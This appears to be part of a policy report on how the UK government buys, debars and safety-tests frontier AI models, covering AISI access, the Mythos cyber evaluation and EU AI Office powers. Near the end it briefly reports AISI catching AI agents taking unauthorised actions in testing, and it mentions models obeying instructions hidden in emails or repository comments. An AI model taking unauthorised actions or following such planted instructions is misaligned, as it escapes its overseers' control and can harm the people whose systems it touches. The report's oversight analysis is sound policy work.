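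The grounds for debarment are less well defined than the procedure, because the Act does not define national security and the Cabinet Office deliberately leaves the term open. Jenner & Block's *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs* argues that this gives ministers very wide discretion to debar suppliers "on potentially tenuous grounds". The law firm also warns that a supplier cannot claim damages for a contract it loses while on the list, so the supplier must act during the eight-day standstill. A minister could in principle treat a vendor's refusal of a contract term as a threat, but NSUP's three areas of assessment fit a foreign-controlled company or a vulnerable product much better than a usage policy.

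### No AI vendor on the public list

The UK government has not publicly named an AI vendor as debarred or under investigation. A June 2025 copy of its *Debarment List* describes the list as blank until a minister adds a supplier, and the Cabinet Office's guidance still included the same explanation a year later.

The government may be investigating companies under the Act without announcing it. When an MP asked in December 2025 whether it was investigating any Chinese companies, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis replied in a written answer that the government does not routinely comment on such investigations (*Contracts*, 2025). However, in the week the Act took effect, ministers named seven companies they planned to investigate for professional misconduct connected with the Grenfell Tower fire (Inside Housing, *Government to investigate seven Grenfell suppliers under new Procurement Act*).

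Ministers have since sought a more secretive power over private buyers. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government published in August. They would let a minister order a power company, hospital or data centre to stop buying from a vendor, or to remove equipment it had installed. The public notice would normally name the company that received the order, but not necessarily the vendor. The minister would not have to send the vendor a copy, and could cite national security as a reason not to hear from it.

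An AI company could therefore lose customers across a whole industry without learning why. It would have more protection against losing the government's own business, which is strange, because a government ordinarily has more freedom over its own purchases than over other people's. Secrecy may sometimes protect an intelligence source, but a vendor can't correct a mistake in an order it doesn't know about.

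### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

While the government was setting up the debarment system, it was also making agreements with the companies whose models it hoped to use. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AI, published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on February 14, ten days before the Procurement Act took effect. According to Anthropic, the two sides agreed to explore how Claude could help people find government information and use public services online, and to develop good practice for using frontier AI in government.

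OpenAI followed in July with the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). Its subjects include AI in public services, possible investment in British data centres and the exchange of technical information with AISI. Google DeepMind reached a similar agreement in December 2025 that puts more emphasis on science and includes an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

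These memoranda state intentions. They aren't purchase contracts and don't oblige the government to spend a particular sum on the companies' products. A department that wants to pay for one of these products still has to follow the procurement rules, which normally require it to invite competing bids.

A memorandum can still help a company win business. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, beginning with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on the memorandum. A company that has spent months discussing a department's problems with its officials will usually write a better bid than one that first learns of those problems from a tender. Officials may also come to define the problem in terms of the product they know.

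Small pilots increase this advantage. The Act's exclusion and debarment rules do not apply to contracts below a certain value, though UK government guidance suggests that buyers check the debarment list anyway. A department could begin with a cheap trial and hold a full competition only once its staff depended on the product. The General Services Administration's one-dollar deals created a similar risk in the United States.

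The government now wants more central coordination of larger purchases. Procurement Policy Note 025, issued in June 2026, treats AI as one of four sectors critical to national security, alongside steel, shipbuilding and energy infrastructure. Mondaq's *Procuring With Strategic Intent And A Focus On National Security* explains that central government bodies must consult a "sector lead" when planning certain AI purchases, including AI for critical infrastructure or AI that handles sensitive personal data and is worth £5 million or more. DSIT was the sector lead for AI until the government broke up the department in July, and Mondaq expects the Cabinet Office to take over the role.

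Departments must also consider whether to use the Act's national security exemption, which can release them from its tendering rules. Mondaq's *UK Public Procurement* stresses that they must justify its use case by case. Britain has no major frontier developer, so a department that wants the most capable model will probably still have to choose among American companies, though the policy can reduce its dependence on any one of them.

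### How AISI gets access to models

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and it cannot compel a company to submit one. Ministers seldom disclose which models it has. When asked about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in January 2026, Narayan cited commercial and security sensitivities and said that AISI aims to publish results where possible (*Artificial Intelligence*, written answer to Parliament, 2026).

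In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that American testing organisations had received the model and that no developer had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access.

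Kelly (2026) reported on September 25, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that AISI might not receive the two companies' next models either. Press reports said this was because the White House had asked the companies to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. If so, they may have had little choice, especially Anthropic after the June export controls.

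By October the UK's access had improved. Kanishka Narayan, now AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

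Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would work reasonably well for a product like Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells to the public. Such a law would have done little to get Mythos 5.1 tested if Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain, and Parliament cannot overrule an American export order.

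AISI's relationship with CAISI, its American counterpart, doesn't solve this problem. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published their findings. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom promises staff exchanges and closer work on measuring models and understanding what the most advanced ones can do. Staff exchanges and common methods let each institute interpret the other's results, but they don't give AISI a right to an American company's model or to CAISI's classified findings.

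If American officials keep a model from AISI, they lose a second opinion from a team larger than CAISI's. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the loss of access a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI.

### The Mythos evaluation and the advice that followed

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published the results within days of Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

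The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. An attacker has to chain the steps across many machines, so one missed password can end the attempt. Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

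Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Average progress is a steadier measure. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

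The simulated network was an easier target than most large companies because nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not show whether it could attack the equipment.

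Ministers used the findings almost immediately in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders on April 15 (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that Mythos was substantially better at cyber attacks than any model AISI had assessed before, and that, by AISI's estimate, frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse their response to a serious attack, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that defends British networks. They also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections against common attacks.

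Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published a similar warning in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The following week Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and follow the NCSC's advice.

The letter's advice was ordinary, but it fit AISI's finding that Mythos could defeat weak defences, because most of the recommended measures strengthen such defences. The letter left out AISI's caveats about the absence of defenders in its tests, which matter to a bank with a full-time security team. It did not discuss whether anyone should buy Mythos.

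### Do test results reach government buyers?

AISI has had a more direct influence on how departments use models they already have. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, brought nine government organisations together for weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to search the government's published code for flaws. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC worked with them. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month, at a cost of £13,000 in model charges.

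That is about £32 per finding, excluding the salaries of the people who checked each one. Departments already knew about some of the problems and had contained them. Others were serious, including one through which a stranger could make a government system run their instructions by posting a specially written comment on a public code repository. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

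AISI's research found that, with a well-designed process, many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code, and the trial supported this. A department therefore may not need the most capable model, or a special arrangement with the one company that sells it. The teams used public code, so they could send it to the model developers' servers with little extra review. The next phase will include private code, and departments will have to decide how far they trust each vendor with it.

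No clear rule connects AISI's tests to exclusion. NSUP's debarment protocol does not mention AISI, but under it investigators can use information from other departments and are asked to look for technical vulnerabilities. If AISI found that a model readily obeyed instructions hidden in emails, that would be relevant evidence. Sharing it should be easier now that both teams belong to the Cabinet Office.

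### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

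The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle its concerns, it can demand access to the model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

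These powers apply to the whole market, so if the Commission ordered a model's withdrawal, a French bakery and a German ministry would both lose access to it. But the AI Office cannot tell either of them to buy a particular model, or bar a vendor from government contracts because its owners seem untrustworthy. An American exclusion order, by contrast, affects only government business.

The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The French army can therefore choose a model for targeting that the Dutch government has rejected, and neither needs approval from Brussels or the other. This allows for the states' different alliances and intelligence, but a small country may have to judge a model with much less expertise than Britain or the United States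 has. In April, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre could only review what Anthropic had published about Mythos Preview, because the model was unavailable for independent testing.

### Europe's access to Mythos

European bodies waited much longer for Mythos than AISI did. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to obtain access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offered access later that month. The two sides then spent months negotiating its scope, and the American export controls in June complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

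On September 10 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA was already testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had obtained about a week after launch.

ENISA appears to have gained access to Mythos by agreement, as the Commission's spokesperson credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Clubic is probably wrong to call the access one of the first practical uses of Article 55 of the AI Act, which lists developers' duties. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand a model for testing. The new powers may still have encouraged Anthropic to conclude the talks, which ended five weeks after the powers took effect.

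Britain got the first Mythos model quickly through goodwill, and the EU later gained legal powers that Britain lacks. Neither had Mythos 5.1 in September. The AI Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market, so the AI Office may have no authority over a developer's most dangerous model if the developer doesn't release it there.

### Partner, customer and tester

The British government has signed a memorandum with Anthropic, hired it to help build a public service, and tested whether its models are dangerous. The July reorganisation, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), made one department responsible for AI strategy, public sector adoption and AISI. That department already housed NSUP. Its ministers want AI projects to succeed and need developers' cooperation to test models, but they may one day have to decide whether to debar one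 of those developers.

This can distort decisions even when everyone acts honestly. If AISI found that a model behind the GOV.UK assistant often gave jobseekers wrong advice about benefits, publishing the result would embarrass the department that ran the project. It might also annoy the developer, whose next model AISI hoped to receive. Officials might raise the problem privately and publish later, and outsiders would never know about the delay.

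The government responds that close relationships make testing possible. In response to the Mythos 5.1 report, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Kendall and Jarvis describe AISI's work as an "independently verified, robust assessment", and it is independent at least in the sense that the developers don't write the results.

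AISI's record gives this answer some support. TNW reports that in August the institute's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, a finding neither company would have wanted to publicise. The Mythos evaluation is weaker evidence of independence, because finding that a model is the best yet at hacking warns the public but also makes the model more attractive to security agencies that might buy it.

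Some conflict of interest is unavoidable, because a government that refused all business with the developers it tests would have to give up frontier models or stop testing them. Ministers could reduce the conflict by giving AISI's director the final say over publication, with redactions only for security, and by publishing a list of the models that AISI requested but did not receive. They could also require departments to disclose any memorandum with a bidder when they award an AI contract, so that competitors could see whether the winner had helped to shape the project.
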